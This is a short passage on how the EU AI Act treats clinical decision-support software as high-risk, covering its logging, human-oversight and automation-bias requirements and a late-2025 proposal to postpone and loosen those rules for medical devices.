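The EU has no equivalent exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device, and if it needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Act classes its AI as high-risk. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow effective human oversight, including the ability to disregard or override an output. It also calls for providers to make the people overseeing the system aware of automation bias. In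 late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements and loosening them for medical devices, so a hospital can't rely on the dates in the original Act.
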